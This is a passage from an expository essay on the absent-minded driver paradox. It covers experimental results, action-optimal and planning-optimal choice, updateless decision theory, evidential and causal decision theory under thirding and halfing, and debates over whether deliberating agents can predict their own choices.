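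Levati and colleagues removed the time limit and let people choose probabilities at both stages. Their 144 students in Jena filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls, each marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew a ball to decide each move. In the planning stage they filled one urn per map, and it was used at both exits. In the second stage they made 144 decisions, filling a new urn each time. Every map came up twice, mixed in with so many others that they could hardly remember it. It came up again even if they had exited the first time, but then the second decision did not affect their payoff.

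When planning, the students sensibly put in more "continue" balls for the maps where the best plan called for more. When they saw the maps again, they put in fewer "continue" balls on average for each of the ten maps with a conflict between plan and exit, in all four versions of the experiment. Of these 40 differences, 37 were statistically significant at the 10% level.

Two of the versions used *induced* forgetting, in which the first appearance of a map always counted as its first exit, so a student late in the session could guess that she was probably at a second exit. To prevent this, the other two versions *imposed* the uncertainty by deciding at random which appearance counted as which exit. In one version of each kind, the students also had to guess which exit they were at and bet on it. One map used the driver's payoffs multiplied by ten. The average percentages of "continue" balls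 on that map were as follows.

| Version | In the plan | At the exits |
|---|---|---|
| Induced, no guesses | 77 | 53 |
| Induced, with guesses | 78 | 44 |
| Imposed, no guesses | 80 | 76 |
| Imposed, with guesses | 74 | 69 |

The best plan for this map is 67. A driver who made that plan and then revised it with a fixed α would drop to 33, both under the experiment's rules and on the highway. None of the four averages fell that far, and in the imposed versions the averages at the exits stayed above 67. The drop from 80 to 76 could easily be due to chance. Over all ten maps, the students continued 69% as often as they had planned in the induced versions and 85% as often in the imposed ones, so part of the larger effect in the induced versions probably comes from clues about how late it was.

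On two maps where continuing was clearly best, the students put in 97 or 98 "continue" balls when planning and 95 or 96 at the exits. But on a map with payoffs of 50, 10 and 30, where both the plan and Piccione and Rubinstein's reasoning at the exit favour leaving, the average number of "continue" balls rose from 2 when planning to 23 at the exits. So the students had not simply grown keener to leave as the session went on. Levati and colleagues suspect that some students acted as if they knew they were at the second exit, where continuing would be better.

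The guesses support this. In the imposed versions, a guess about the exit was no better than a coin toss, and a student had no reason to act on it. On the map with the driver's payoffs, students who guessed "first" put in 75 "continue" balls on average, and students who guessed "second" put in 59.

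## Which way of choosing at the exit agrees with the plan

When the driver talks himself out of p = 2/3, he is at one exit but chooses a probability for both. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that he can't do this, because at an exit he controls only what he does there. He does know that any reasoning that convinces him at this exit will also convince him at the other. They let him use this to predict what he does at the other exit, but not to choose it.

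### One act at a time

On this view, the driver must distinguish between p, the probability of continuing that he is now choosing for the exit in front of him, and c, the probability with which he expects himself to continue at the other exit, whether that exit is behind him or ahead. His chance of having already passed an exit depends on c, so he believes he is at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + c).

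If he is at the first exit, he gets past it with probability p and then expects 4(1 − c) + c = 4 − 3c at the second. If he is at the second, he expects 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. Weighting these by his belief gives

[p(4 − 3c) + c(4 − 3p)]/(1 + c) = (4p + 4c − 6pc)/(1 + c).

With c fixed, the graph is a straight line in p with slope (4 − 6c)/(1 + c).

| c | α | Value of leaving | Value of continuing |
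|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 1.78 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |

If he expects c to be below 2/3, he should continue for certain, and if he expects it to be above 2/3, he should leave for certain. Either way, he does something he didn't expect of himself. The only expectation he has no reason to act against is c = 2/3, because every p is then worth 8/5. Aumann and colleagues call such a choice *action-optimal*, meaning that it is best at the exit, given that he makes the same choice at the other one. The rule that is best in the bar is *planning-optimal*, and for the driver the two are the same.

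The driver still rates his prospects higher at an exit (1.6) than he did in the bar (1.33). But no alternative looks better to him, so he has no reason to change his plan. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* similarly concludes that the driver's evaluations shift over time, but that he only appears to be in danger of abandoning his plan.

Averaging over visits gives the right answer here, although it gave the wrong one when the driver reconsidered his whole rule. Suppose he again makes 900 journeys with p = 2/3. On each of his 900 visits to the first exit, continuing is worth 2 more than leaving, because he still has the second exit ahead of him. On each of his 600 visits to the second exit, continuing is worth 3 less. The gains and losses both total 1,800, so they cancel out. When he reconsidered the whole rule, he credited each visit with the payoff of a whole journey, so he counted journeys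 with two visits twice. Here he credits each visit only with the difference made by one act, and a journey with two visits does contain two acts.

The agreement with the plan is exact. Multiplying the slope of the driver's line by the average number of visits per journey, 1 + c, gives 4 − 6c, which is also the slope of the planned payoff 4p − 3p² at p = c. He is therefore indifferent at the exit exactly when c maximizes the planned payoff.

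### Why toss the coin at all?

A driver who expects c = 2/3 is indifferent between tossing his coin, leaving and continuing. If he then continues at both exits because it is less trouble, he earns 1. Schwarz adds that the driver knows he would be just as indifferent at the other exit, and asks how he can be sure that he uses the 2/3 coin there.

Aumann and colleagues answer that the driver can coordinate his acts only at the planning stage. In the bar he has a good reason to choose 2/3, and at the exit he only has to check that he has no reason to depart from it.

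The driver is indifferent only to departing from 2/3 at a single exit. Suppose somebody picks one of the two exits at random before each journey, and the driver uses some other p there and 2/3 at the other exit. He earns 2p on average if the first exit was picked and 8/3 − 2p if the second was. These average to 4/3 whatever p is, so the departure doesn't change his average payoff. If he uses the same p at both exits, his average payoff falls by 3(p − 2/3)². The exit calculation correctly evaluates a departure at one exit but doesn't cover departures at both.

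This seems to me a good enough reply for a driver who has a plan.

It is weaker for a driver who finds himself on the highway without a plan, because his reason for tossing the coin would then have to come from the calculation at the exit, which doesn't provide one.

### When he has no suitable coin

A driver who can't randomize has the same problem as before. Whichever act he expects of himself, the other looks better, as the top and bottom rows of the table show. So neither pure rule is action-optimal, although "always continue" is clearly the better plan.

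Aumann and colleagues considered the case without coins "not particularly interesting". Piccione and Rubinstein disagree, as does Schwarz. Suppose the driver does have a coin, but only a fair one, which he can toss once at each exit. Tossing it is his best available rule, with a planned payoff of 1.25. But if he expects to toss it (c = 1/2), continuing is worth 2 and tossing only 1.67, so he prefers to continue. Once he expects to continue, he prefers to leave, and once he expects to leave, he prefers to continue. Schwarz also complains that action-optimality doesn't rank coins other than the ideal one, so the driver can't use it to decide how much to pay for a fair coin.

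(Schwarz's draft goes too far in one respect. It states that no choice is action-optimal if the first exit leads to another motel, also worth 1. The value at an exit is then (1 + 3p + 4c − 6pc)/(1 + c), which is flat at c = 1/2, and 1/2 is also the best plan for those payoffs.)

The method fails without a coin because it measures the effect of small changes. The figure of 2 in the bottom row means only that a driver who always continues would gain by leaving on very rare occasions. He needs a coin to do that, because without one his only other rule is to leave every time, which earns him nothing.

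### A driver with two selves

Piccione and Rubinstein had published the same calculation in their original paper, and they thank Aumann and the game theorist Roger Myerson for helping shape it. They start from a method that the economist Robert Strotz proposed in 1956 for people who can't control what they will do later. It treats such a person as several selves, one for each information set, who want the same thing but choose separately. The driver has only one information set, so he would have one self, who would choose for both exits and settle on p = 4/9.

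Their *modified multiself* approach gives him a self for each visit. Each self assumes that the other self will follow the original rule, whatever it does itself. A rule is modified multiself consistent if no self could do better by replacing an act the rule sometimes prescribes with another. Their Proposition 3 states that every best behavioural strategy passes this test in any decision problem with imperfect recall.

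The result holds only if the self forms its location belief by counting visits. If it counts journeys instead, then under the rule of continuing with probability 2/3, its probability α of being at the first exit is also 2/3. Leaving is then worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3 and continuing is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3, so it prefers to continue with certainty.

The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether the driver has to think this way. Aumann and colleagues consider it the only correct analysis, while Piccione and Rubinstein consider it one reasonable assumption among several. In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein ask what "mysterious psychic process" would lead a driver to regard a change of mind as a single event when he knows he will face the same circumstances at the next exit. They find it equally natural for him to expect to repeat whatever he decides now. Barton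 Lipman, another contributor to the 1997 exchange, describes a driver who applies this assumption to his later visits, which leads to 4/9.

Their complaint has some merit. A driver who changes his mind for a reason should expect to change it at the other exit for the same reason. But this supports only predicting his choice there, which Aumann and colleagues allow. Showing that he should choose as if he controlled that other choice takes a further argument.

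### Two agents on one road

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, blames the puzzle on the way Piccione and Rubinstein drew the tree. He holds that we can and should always formulate a decision problem so that no path passes through the same information set twice. His own version is the two-agent game that Huck and Müller tested, in which each agent is equally likely to get the first exit.

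Suppose one agent continues with probability p and the other with probability c. On half of the journeys, the first of these agents comes first and they earn p(4 − 3c). On the other half she comes second and they earn c(4 − 3p). Their expected payoff is

½p(4 − 3c) + ½c(4 − 3p) = 2p + 2c − 3pc,

which is the same expression as for the driver with a red sign and a blue one. If both agents use the same probability, neither can improve on it only when it is 2/3, and they then earn 4/3.

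The agent who uses p gets a turn on (1 + c)/2 of the journeys. On the rest, her partner leaves at the first exit, for a payoff of 0. Her expected payoff when she gets a turn is therefore the overall expected payoff divided by (1 + c)/2, which is (4p + 4c − 6pc)/(1 + c). Aumann and colleagues get the same formula. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) credits Lipman with pointing out that the two replies differ in form but agree in substance.

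The new tree also makes the location belief uncontroversial. An agent who gets a turn can conclude by ordinary conditionalisation that she is at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + c). A halfer can object that this changes the problem, because Gilboa's agent might not have had a turn and so learns something by getting one, whereas the driver was certain to reach an exit.

Piccione and Rubinstein make two other objections. They doubt that anyone would picture the drive home as a game between two selves who are equally likely to go first and who take each other's behaviour as given. They also point out that the game has another equilibrium, in which the agents split the roles as Huck and Müller's regular partners did. The driver can't split the roles, so the solution to Gilboa's tree agrees with the driver's plan only if we also require both agents to behave alike.

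### Carrying out the plan

In a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asks why Aumann and colleagues didn't let the driver remember his best plan, or work it out again at each exit, and then carry it out. *Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai had proposed, recommends doing this. An updateless agent looks for the rule with the highest expected payoff, as judged from the start, and does whatever that rule prescribes for its situation, rather than looking for the best act in light of what it has learned since.

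Wei Dai writes the driver's decision procedure as a function of a random string and puts it inside a short program that returns the journey's payoff. The procedure then finds the way of answering that maximizes the average payoff, which is to continue with probability 2/3.

This calculation doesn't contain α, and it also works where action-optimality fails. A driver with no coin always continues, and a driver with only a fair coin tosses it. Having the fair coin raises the planned payoff by 0.25.

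Wei Dai was not entirely satisfied with his own answer. He wanted a method that gives the right decisions and also makes sense of the driver's beliefs, but the updateless method doesn't use the probability of being at the first exit. One commenter saw nothing wrong with this, arguing that the probability depends on how the driver decides, so he has to decide first and can work out the probability afterwards.

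Piccione and Rubinstein themselves call commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". So hardly anyone in the dispute denies that the driver should do what he planned. But telling him to follow the plan doesn't show where his reasoning at the exit went wrong, and most of the other proposals try to repair that reasoning.

In Joseph Halpern's 1997 reply, the driver assumes that he is at the first exit whenever he reviews his rule. The rule is then worth 4p − 3p², as in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein find this assumption hard to justify. The driver might reason that if he wanted to change his plan, he would have done so at the first opportunity, so this must be the first. But then, when he finds that he doesn't want to change it, he should also conclude that he could easily be at the second exit.

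### Two decision theories and two kinds of belief

The dispute over what the driver controls is also one between two general theories of choice. In *evidential decision theory*, an agent rates an act by the payoff he would expect if he learned that he had chosen it. In *causal decision theory*, he counts only the act's effects. The driver's choice at one exit is strong evidence of his choice at the other but doesn't cause it, so an evidential driver sets c equal to p, while a causal driver holds c fixed.

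Schwarz combines each theory with thirding and with halfing.

| Theory and belief | Value at an exit | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, thirder | (4p + 4c − 6pc)/(1 + c) | Stable only at 2/3 |
| Evidential, thirder | (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p) | Chooses 0.53 |
| Evidential, halfer | 4p − 3p² | Chooses 2/3 |
| Causal, halfer | Depends on p and c | Never settles |

When the evidential halfer considers using p at every exit, he may be at the first exit and about to leave, at the first and about to continue, or at the second. Counting by journeys, he gives these three cases probabilities of 1 − p, p/2 and p/2.

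In the first case he gets 0. In the second he will reach the second exit and use p there, which is worth 4 − 3p. In the third he is already there, which is also worth 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is

(1 − p) × 0 + (p/2)(4 − 3p) + (p/2)(4 − 3p) = 4p − 3p².

This is the planned payoff for every p. An evidential halfer can therefore rank all his coins at the exit as he did in the bar, and without a coin he will still always continue.

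The causal halfer is in trouble. He holds c fixed, so his α is 1 − c/2. If he is at the first exit, he thinks a coin with probability p will take him past it with probability only p/(2 − p), for the reason that came up when the passer-by told him where he was. His value for p is

(1 − c/2) × p/(2 − p) × (4 − 3c) + (c/2)(4 − 3p).

The fraction p/(2 − p) makes the graph convex, so one of the pure acts is always best. The driver wants to continue if c is below about 0.743 and to exit if it is above. At 0.743, continuing and exiting are each worth about 1.49, but randomizing with that same probability of continuing is worth only 1.32.

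Schwarz's *Absentmindedness and persistent instability* works through the same problem with payoffs of 0, 1 and 0, where the best plan is to toss a fair coin. A causal halfer who expects to toss a fair coin values the toss at 1/4, but continuing for certain is worth 3/8 by Schwarz's formula. (He gives 1/2, apparently an arithmetical slip, which doesn't affect his point.) Most unstable decisions become stable once the agent can randomize, so Schwarz finds it strange that this one doesn't.

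Schwarz tentatively suggests a way out for the causal halfer. The driver is certain that he will choose the same coin at both exits, so perhaps he should ignore every possibility in which he doesn't, even when he considers what his choice would cause. This would make c equal to p and restore the planned payoff, but it would also remove most of the difference between the two theories in this case.

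The causal thirder and the evidential halfer agree with the plan because each counts a long journey correctly. The causal thirder counts it as two visits and considers one act on each, while the evidential halfer counts it once and considers both acts together. The evidential thirder overcounts it by considering both acts on each of the two visits. The causal halfer gives too little weight to the second exit, where leaving is the right act, so he is too inclined to continue.

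The driver's case alone therefore can't show whether thirders or halfers are right, or which decision theory is correct. It can show only that some pairs of belief and decision theory fit together. Anyone who rejects thirding because it leads to 0.53 has to explain why the belief is at fault rather than evidential decision theory.

### What holds beyond the driver

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2022 that both pairings work for any finite decision problem with imperfect recall. Tewolde and colleagues restate and reprove this result. They first extend the two kinds of belief to every information set. Under *generalised thirding*, the probability of being at a given point is the average number of visits to that point divided by the average number of visits to the whole set. Under *generalised double halving*, the probability of being on the way to a given ending is its planned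 probability divided by the probability of reaching the set at all. Endings that don't pass through the set get probability zero. The driver always reaches an exit, so he divides by 1 and gives his three destinations the same probabilities as he did in the bar.

An agent's rule is an evidential equilibrium if, at every information set he might reach, he could not do better by switching to different odds on all visits to that set. It is a causal equilibrium if he could not do better by changing his act on a single visit. In both cases he assumes that he follows his rule everywhere else. By the theorem, every best plan is an evidential equilibrium with generalised double halving, and every such equilibrium is also a causal equilibrium with generalised thirding.

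The proof of the first part starts from the fact that an agent's chance of reaching an information set doesn't depend on what he does there. Dividing by that chance therefore doesn't change how he ranks the odds he could use in the set, and he ranks highest the odds that give the highest planned payoff when the rest of the plan stays the same. A best plan must already use such odds, because otherwise he could improve it by changing them.

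The second part uses the slopes again. If an agent slightly raises the probability of an act on every visit to a set, his planned payoff changes at a rate equal to his average number of visits times the value of taking that act once. So if another act were worth more than one he sometimes takes, he could raise his planned payoff by shifting a little probability to it. No such gain is possible in an evidential equilibrium.

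Neither statement holds in reverse. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses left, centre or right. If she goes left, she faces the same choice again without knowing that she has faced it before. At another information set she chooses X or Y. She gets 5 if she goes left, then right, then chooses X, 1 if she goes right at once and then chooses Y, and 0 otherwise. Her best plan is to choose left or right with equal probability and then choose X, which gives her 5/4 on average.

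Suppose she always goes right and then chooses Y, for a payoff of 1. Her rule is an evidential equilibrium, because she can't raise this payoff by changing her odds at just one information set and would have to change both together. Now suppose her rule is to go to the centre and choose X, for a payoff of 0. This is a causal equilibrium, because changing a single act still earns her nothing: she needs to go left once and right once to get the 5. It isn't an evidential equilibrium, since she could do better by tossing a coin between left and right on every visit.

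Without absentmindedness, the two kinds of equilibrium are the same, because no journey passes through the same information set twice. In the driver's own problem, all three tests select only 2/3, but this depends on his payoffs. If the first exit and the motel were each worth 1 and the second exit 0, his planned payoff would be 1 − p + p², which is lowest at p = 1/2. Yet a causal thirder at an exit who expected to use a fair coin would value leaving and continuing at 2/3 each, so he would see no reason to change that rule.

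Something similar happens when Lambert and colleagues extend the modified multiself approach to several players. In their example, a policeman chases the driver. A camera guarantees that he will catch her if she takes the second exit, so he waits either at the first exit, with probability q, or further along the highway. She gets 1 if she escapes, and she escapes with probability p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q). For any q strictly between 0 and 1, this is a convex function of p, so she does best with a pure rule. But if she follows a pure rule, he knows where to wait, and then she wants to switch. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies, meaning no pair of strategies that neither player would want to change alone.

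Lambert and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists if each player can reconsider only one act at a time. In this game's equilibrium, the driver continues with probability 0.618 and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability 0.447. She escapes about 38% of the time. Against the same policeman she would escape 55% of the time if she always left at the first exit, so in the bar she would reject the equilibrium rule. But at each exit, leaving and continuing look equally good to her. *Imperfect-Recall Games* extends both kinds of equilibrium to games with several players, where the evidential kind may not exist, as the chase shows.

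Whether the choice at the exit agrees with the plan also depends on how the agent forgets. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver who would recognise the first exit but can't tell at the second which one he has reached. Ordinary information sets can't represent him, because if two exits are in the same set, he can't tell which one he has reached at either of them. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, drops this restriction and constructs a case in which the best plan is no longer action-optimal.

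## Whether the driver should have beliefs about his own choice

In Aumann and colleagues' analysis, the driver decides what to do at an exit by first predicting what he does at the other one. This is easy if he remembers his rule. But two small examples show how knowing his rule might also harm him, whether or not he knows how his next coin toss will land.

### Sure of the worse pair

In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an agent moves left or right, forgets which way she went, and then moves left or right again. Suppose she gets 2 for going right both times, 1 for going left both times and 0 for a mismatch.

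If she is sure that she goes left both times, she has no reason to change either move. Going right first looks worth 0, because she expects to go left afterwards. Going right second also looks worth 0, because she believes she has already gone left. So she goes left twice and gets 1.

Now suppose she has no idea which way she goes, so she gives each direction a probability of 1/2. At either move, left is worth 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 and right is worth 1/2 × 2 = 1, so she goes right both times and gets 2. She would do the same if she gave right any probability above 1/3, so she could go left only if she gave left a probability of at least 2/3.

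Being sure of her rule lowers this agent's payoff by 1, but it is hard to see how she became sure. If she had planned both moves together, she would have compared payoffs of 2 and 1 and chosen correctly. Remembering that plan would then do her no harm. She must have planned badly, followed an old habit, or believed someone's forecast.

With other payoffs, she needs to know her rule. If both matching pairs had a payoff of 2, forgetting which one she had planned would lower her average payoff by 1, much as forgetting hurts the agent in the symmetrical match-nature game.

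### A driver with no coin and no opinion

The agent who expects to go left has a belief that confirms itself, but a driver who cannot randomize has a belief that undermines itself. Let w be the probability he assigns, when at an exit, to his rule being "always continue", and suppose the only alternative is "always leave". If his rule is to leave, he must be at the first exit, and if it is to continue, he is equally likely to be at either exit.

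Leaving gets him home only if he is at the second exit, which has probability w/2, so leaving is worth 4 × w/2 = 2w. Continuing takes him to the motel if his rule is to continue. If his rule is to leave, breaking it once brings him to the second exit, where he follows it and gets home. So continuing is worth w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − 3w.

| The driver | w | Leaving | Continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure that he leaves | 0 | 0 | 4 |
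| Even belief in the bar, halfer | 1/2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Even belief in the bar, thirder | 2/3 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Indifferent | 4/5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Sure that he continues | 1 | 2 | 1 |

(The thirder's w rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when he reaches an exit, because he counts visits and the rule of continuing produces two of them.)

As before, a driver who is sure that he continues wants to leave, and if he left at the first exit he would get 0. A driver who set out with no opinion about his rule prefers to continue, whether he is a thirder or a halfer, so he reaches the motel and gets 1, the most he can get without tossing a coin.

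For the thirder this is not a coincidence. Let the first exit be worth a, the second b and the motel d. If he began by thinking that his rule was equally likely to be "always leave" or "always continue", then at an exit three possibilities are equally likely for him: he is at the first and his rule is to leave, he is at the first and his rule is to continue, or he is at the second. Leaving is worth (2a + b)/3 and continuing is worth (b + 2d)/3. So he prefers to continue exactly when d is greater than a, which is also when "always continue" is the better pure rule.

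The halfer can choose badly. With payoffs of 1 for the first exit, 4 for the second and 0 for the motel, he values continuing at 2 and leaving at 1.75. He therefore continues to the motel and gets 0, although always leaving would have earned him 1.

With three exits, the thirder can go wrong too, so not knowing one's rule does not always prevent the mistake. Suppose home is at the third exit and still worth 4, the first two exits are worth 0 and the motel is worth 1. "Always continue" is still the better pure rule. But a thirder who initially thought the two pure rules equally likely values leaving at 1 and continuing at 3/4, so he leaves at the first exit and gets 0. (The halfer values them at 2/3 and 1/2.)

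Both examples also assume that the agent chooses one act at a time. An agent who chooses both moves together compares payoffs of 2 and 1, and a driver who chooses for both exits compares payoffs of 1 and 0. Neither needs to consult a belief about what they will do.

The driver also has to stay ignorant after making up his mind. Once he concludes he should continue, he knows he would reach the same conclusion at the other exit, so his w rises to 1 and leaving looks better. Schwarz raises this difficulty for a driver who chooses whatever is best given total ignorance of his own choice. The agent with two moves doesn't have this difficulty, because when she concludes she should go right, she can be certain of going right both times, which only makes right more attractive.

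Even if the driver could keep himself ignorant, he would earn at most 1, which he could also get by remembering and following his rule.

### Whether a deliberator can predict herself

The driver who is sure of his rule and the driver who has no opinion about it both give a probability to what they are about to do. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that nobody should do this while deciding. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of this view. The weak thesis is that an agent choosing among options gives none of them a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all. The weak thesis rules out only the driver who is sure, while the strong thesis rules out both. Levi and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defend the strong thesis.

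One of Spohn's arguments is that an agent's bets on her own acts don't reveal how probable she thinks those acts are, as the odds she accepts on other events normally would. Suppose she prefers act B to act A by 4 units of utility, and somebody offers her a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if she does A. The net gain of 5 outweighs her preference for B, so she takes the bet and does A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds, but she turns it down because its net gain is only 2. Her answer depends on the net gain and not on the odds.

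Levi uses bets to argue for a different conclusion. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and can bet on doing A. She can guarantee a win by doing A, so she would pay up to the full prize for the bet. If her betting rate is her probability, she is certain that she will do A. The weak thesis then implies that B is not open to her. The same reasoning applies to every inferior option in every decision, so a theory of rational choice would never have anything to rule out. Levi would rather give up the agent's probabilities for her own choices than accept this result.

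Rabinowicz replies that an agent may be willing to do A and bet that she will, but not to make the bet on its own. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he doubts whether he will swerve. Levi answers that an agent who considers the bet on its own is not deciding about A at that moment, so her case is irrelevant.

Rabinowicz concedes that bets can't measure the probability of an act while the agent is choosing it, because the offer of a bet changes her reasons. A bet could measure the probability of a future act if she forgot the bet as soon as she made it, but with a present choice she has no time to forget. He concludes that an agent can have a probability that her bets don't reveal.

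Spohn's other, simpler argument is that an agent picks the option she likes best, however probable it is, so she has no use for the probabilities of her options. Levi agrees, and stresses that he considers them useless, not incoherent. Rabinowicz answers that an agent has no reason to discard a harmless belief for which she still has evidence. The belief may also save her effort, since she needn't spend long considering an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose.

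*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes at length from the philosopher James Joyce, who also defends act probabilities. He accepts that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, and he keeps an act's probability out of the calculation of its expected utility. But he thinks an agent needs beliefs about her own decisions to understand how she brings her acts about. These beliefs are unusual because they are self-fulfilling. Her growing confidence that she will decide on an act is itself evidence that she will. Joyce infers that she may ignore any other evidence about what she is likely to do, but only for the act she is deciding on now. He calls this the evidential autonomy thesis.

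Liu and Price consider the disagreement largely verbal. For Frank Ramsey, who defined degrees of belief by the gambles an agent would accept, an intention is not a belief, and the agent can predict her act only once she has formed the intention. Joyce counts the growing intention as a kind of belief. Neither thinks the agent decides by looking at evidence of what she will decide.

### What becomes of the location belief

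Levi and Joyce both keep the probability of an act out of the assessment of that act. The driver can't easily do this. If he thinks he is likely to continue, he has to take seriously the possibility that he is already at the second exit, where he should leave. Even if the probability of his act doesn't appear in the formula for its value, it affects that value through α, his probability of being at the first exit.

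Spohn and Levi recognize that their ban on probabilities for one's own acts must also cover events whose probability depends on the act, since the agent could work back from those to the probability of her act. A driver without a coin can do this with his location. If he is about to leave, he is certainly at the first exit, and if he is about to continue, he has an even chance of being there. So if w is his probability that he is about to continue, his probability of being at the first exit is α = (1 − w) + w/2, which gives w = 2(1 − α). If α is 2/3, for example, w is also 2/3. Since α determines w, a ban on w must also rule out α.

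Aumann and colleagues' passenger can have an α of 2/3 without predicting any of her own choices, since she doesn't control the car.

In a note, Rabinowicz mentions the absent-minded driver as a possible difficulty for the strong thesis. To judge what happens if he continues, the driver has to estimate what he would do at a later exit. Levi allows an agent to predict her future choices, but this driver knows that he decides the same way every time, so his estimate for the next exit is also an estimate for this one. Ramsey thought one could treat one's own future act as something to predict, but "only by dissociating one's future self". Gilboa does this by replacing the driver with two agents. Alan Hájek, who rejects the strong thesis in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), lists Gilboa among its defenders.

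The difficulty is smaller than it looks, because the strong thesis does not rule out conditional probabilities. The driver may still believe that if he continues with probability p at every exit, he is at the first with probability 1/(1 + p). He can then rate each rule by the payoff he would expect if he followed it. Without a coin, he expects 0 if he always leaves and 1 if he always continues, so he keeps to his plan. With a coin, he continues with probability 2/3 if he is a halfer and 0.53 if he is a thirder, as evidential decision theory recommends.

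The driver can't use the method of Aumann and colleagues, though, because it starts from an unconditional prediction, c, of what he does at the other exit. Levi would accept this result, because he holds that his thesis is compatible only with versions of expected-utility theory that rate an option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option.

Joyce's evidential autonomy fits Aumann and colleagues' analysis better. It lets the driver ignore his plan as evidence of what he will do at this exit, but still use it as evidence of what he does at the other. He can then treat c as fixed and choose p freely. But he knows he is just as free at the other exit, so it is unclear why his plan should be good evidence there and not here.

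*Remarks on the absentminded driver* argues that the driver's evaluations shift without giving him a reason to abandon his plan. On this view, he can keep his belief α about his location, which affects how well he thinks he is doing but not what he should do.

### A state that depends on the act

At the end of their original paper, Piccione and Rubinstein also suggest that perhaps the driver should not maximise expected payoff given his beliefs at an exit. In Savage's theory, an agent chooses an act without knowing which state the world is in, and the state doesn't depend on the act. "Being at the second intersection" is not such a state, because the driver gets there only by continuing at the first.

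So a driver without a coin can't treat the value of 2 for leaving as a reason to adopt a new rule, because the probability he assigns to being at the second exit depends on the rule he would be giving up.

Levi remarks that the same proposition can describe an act in one decision and a state in another. The driver has to consider both cases at once, because he can't tell which exit he is at. "I continue at the first exit" describes one of his options if he is at the first exit, and something he has already done if he is at the second.

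The problem can still be put in Savage's terms by treating whole rules as the acts. Without a coin, there is only one state, so the driver has nothing to be uncertain about. Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1. With a coin, suppose each exit has a random number between 0 and 1, fixed before he sets off, and he continues if the number he finds is below p. The states are the possible pairs of numbers, which don't depend on him. The average payoff over them is 4p − 3p², and neither this calculation nor the one without a coin requires α.

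In Gilboa's two-agent game, each agent still has a belief about her location. Chance determines which agent gets the first exit, so an agent's position doesn't depend on her own choice.

These versions remove the dependence in different ways. A driver who chooses a rule doesn't have to ask where he is, while Gilboa's agent asks where she is but controls only one act. The problem arises when the driver chooses a rule for both exits and treats his location as fixed.

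### Decisions that undo themselves

Another use for act probabilities, according to Rabinowicz, is to explain why some decisions are unstable. Schwarz describes the standard example, in which Death has predicted where you will be tomorrow and is waiting for you there. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. If you are 60% sure you will flee, Death is more likely to be in Aleppo, which is a reason to stay. Your confidence that you will flee should then fall. At 50%, neither city looks better and your beliefs can settle.

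Schwarz notes that every decision problem has such a resting point. It determines what you should believe about your choice, but not what you should choose. You can get from the belief to a decision by tossing a coin with the right odds, provided that Death can't predict how it lands.

The driver without a coin has a resting point at w = 4/5, where leaving and continuing are both worth 1.6. His α is then 3/5, the same as for a driver who uses the best coin. But unlike that driver, he always does the same thing at both exits. Even with settled beliefs, a halfer who actually continues on four journeys out of five averages 0.8, less than the 1 he would get by always continuing.

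Joyce's picture of deliberation also has trouble with this case. An agent normally grows more confident that she will take an option as it looks better to her, until she is certain and has decided. But as the driver grows more confident that he will continue, continuing looks worse. His confidence gets stuck at 4/5, so he never becomes certain.

A suitable coin solves the problem for a thirder who considers only what his act causes, because he can settle on 2/3. It doesn't help a halfer who reasons this way, because he always prefers one of the pure acts. If he updates his beliefs each time he changes his mind, his α jumps back and forth between 1/2 and 1. Schwarz adds that this driver may not even be able to begin, because he has to know which coin he would choose before he can calculate which is best, and he can find that out only by calculating which is best.

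Joyce (2012) argues in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* that instability alone doesn't make a choice irrational. An agent may choose something she knows she will regret, as long as it maximises expected utility given all her evidence about what her acts are likely to cause. By this standard, the driver can't justify his choice by his initial belief that he is equally likely to be at either intersection, because his own conclusion that he should continue is further evidence about where he is.

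The driver can change α by changing his mind, but at an exit he can't change where he is. An example in Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* shows the difference. You may take either of two boxes with identical contents. Both contain $100 if a reliable predictor expected you to take the left one, and $10 otherwise. Deciding on the left box makes you confident that it contains $100, but it doesn't put the money there. A friend who could see inside would tell you that it makes no difference which box you take. In such cases, Gallow advises asking how the choice looks to a better-informed observer.

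Gallow applies the lesson to foreknowledge, which is knowledge caused by the future event it is about. If an oracle told the driver at an exit that he would spend the night at the motel, he would be in the same position as the driver who is sure that he continues, and would want to leave. Gallow argues that foreknowledge raises no new problems for causal decision theory. The driver's case is consistent with this, because remembering his rule can put him in the same position.

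The advice is a reason not to choose a rule for its effect on α. A driver who changes p from 2/3 to 0.53 raises his α from 0.60 to 0.65, but if he is at the second exit, the change doesn't move him to the first. The advice doesn't settle what he should do instead. Anyone who looked into the boxes would say that the choice made no difference, whatever they saw, whereas an observer would tell the driver to continue if he was at the first exit and to leave if he was at the second. If he is choosing only what to do at the exit he has reached, he needs α to weigh these two answers against each other.

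## What the lost memory is worth

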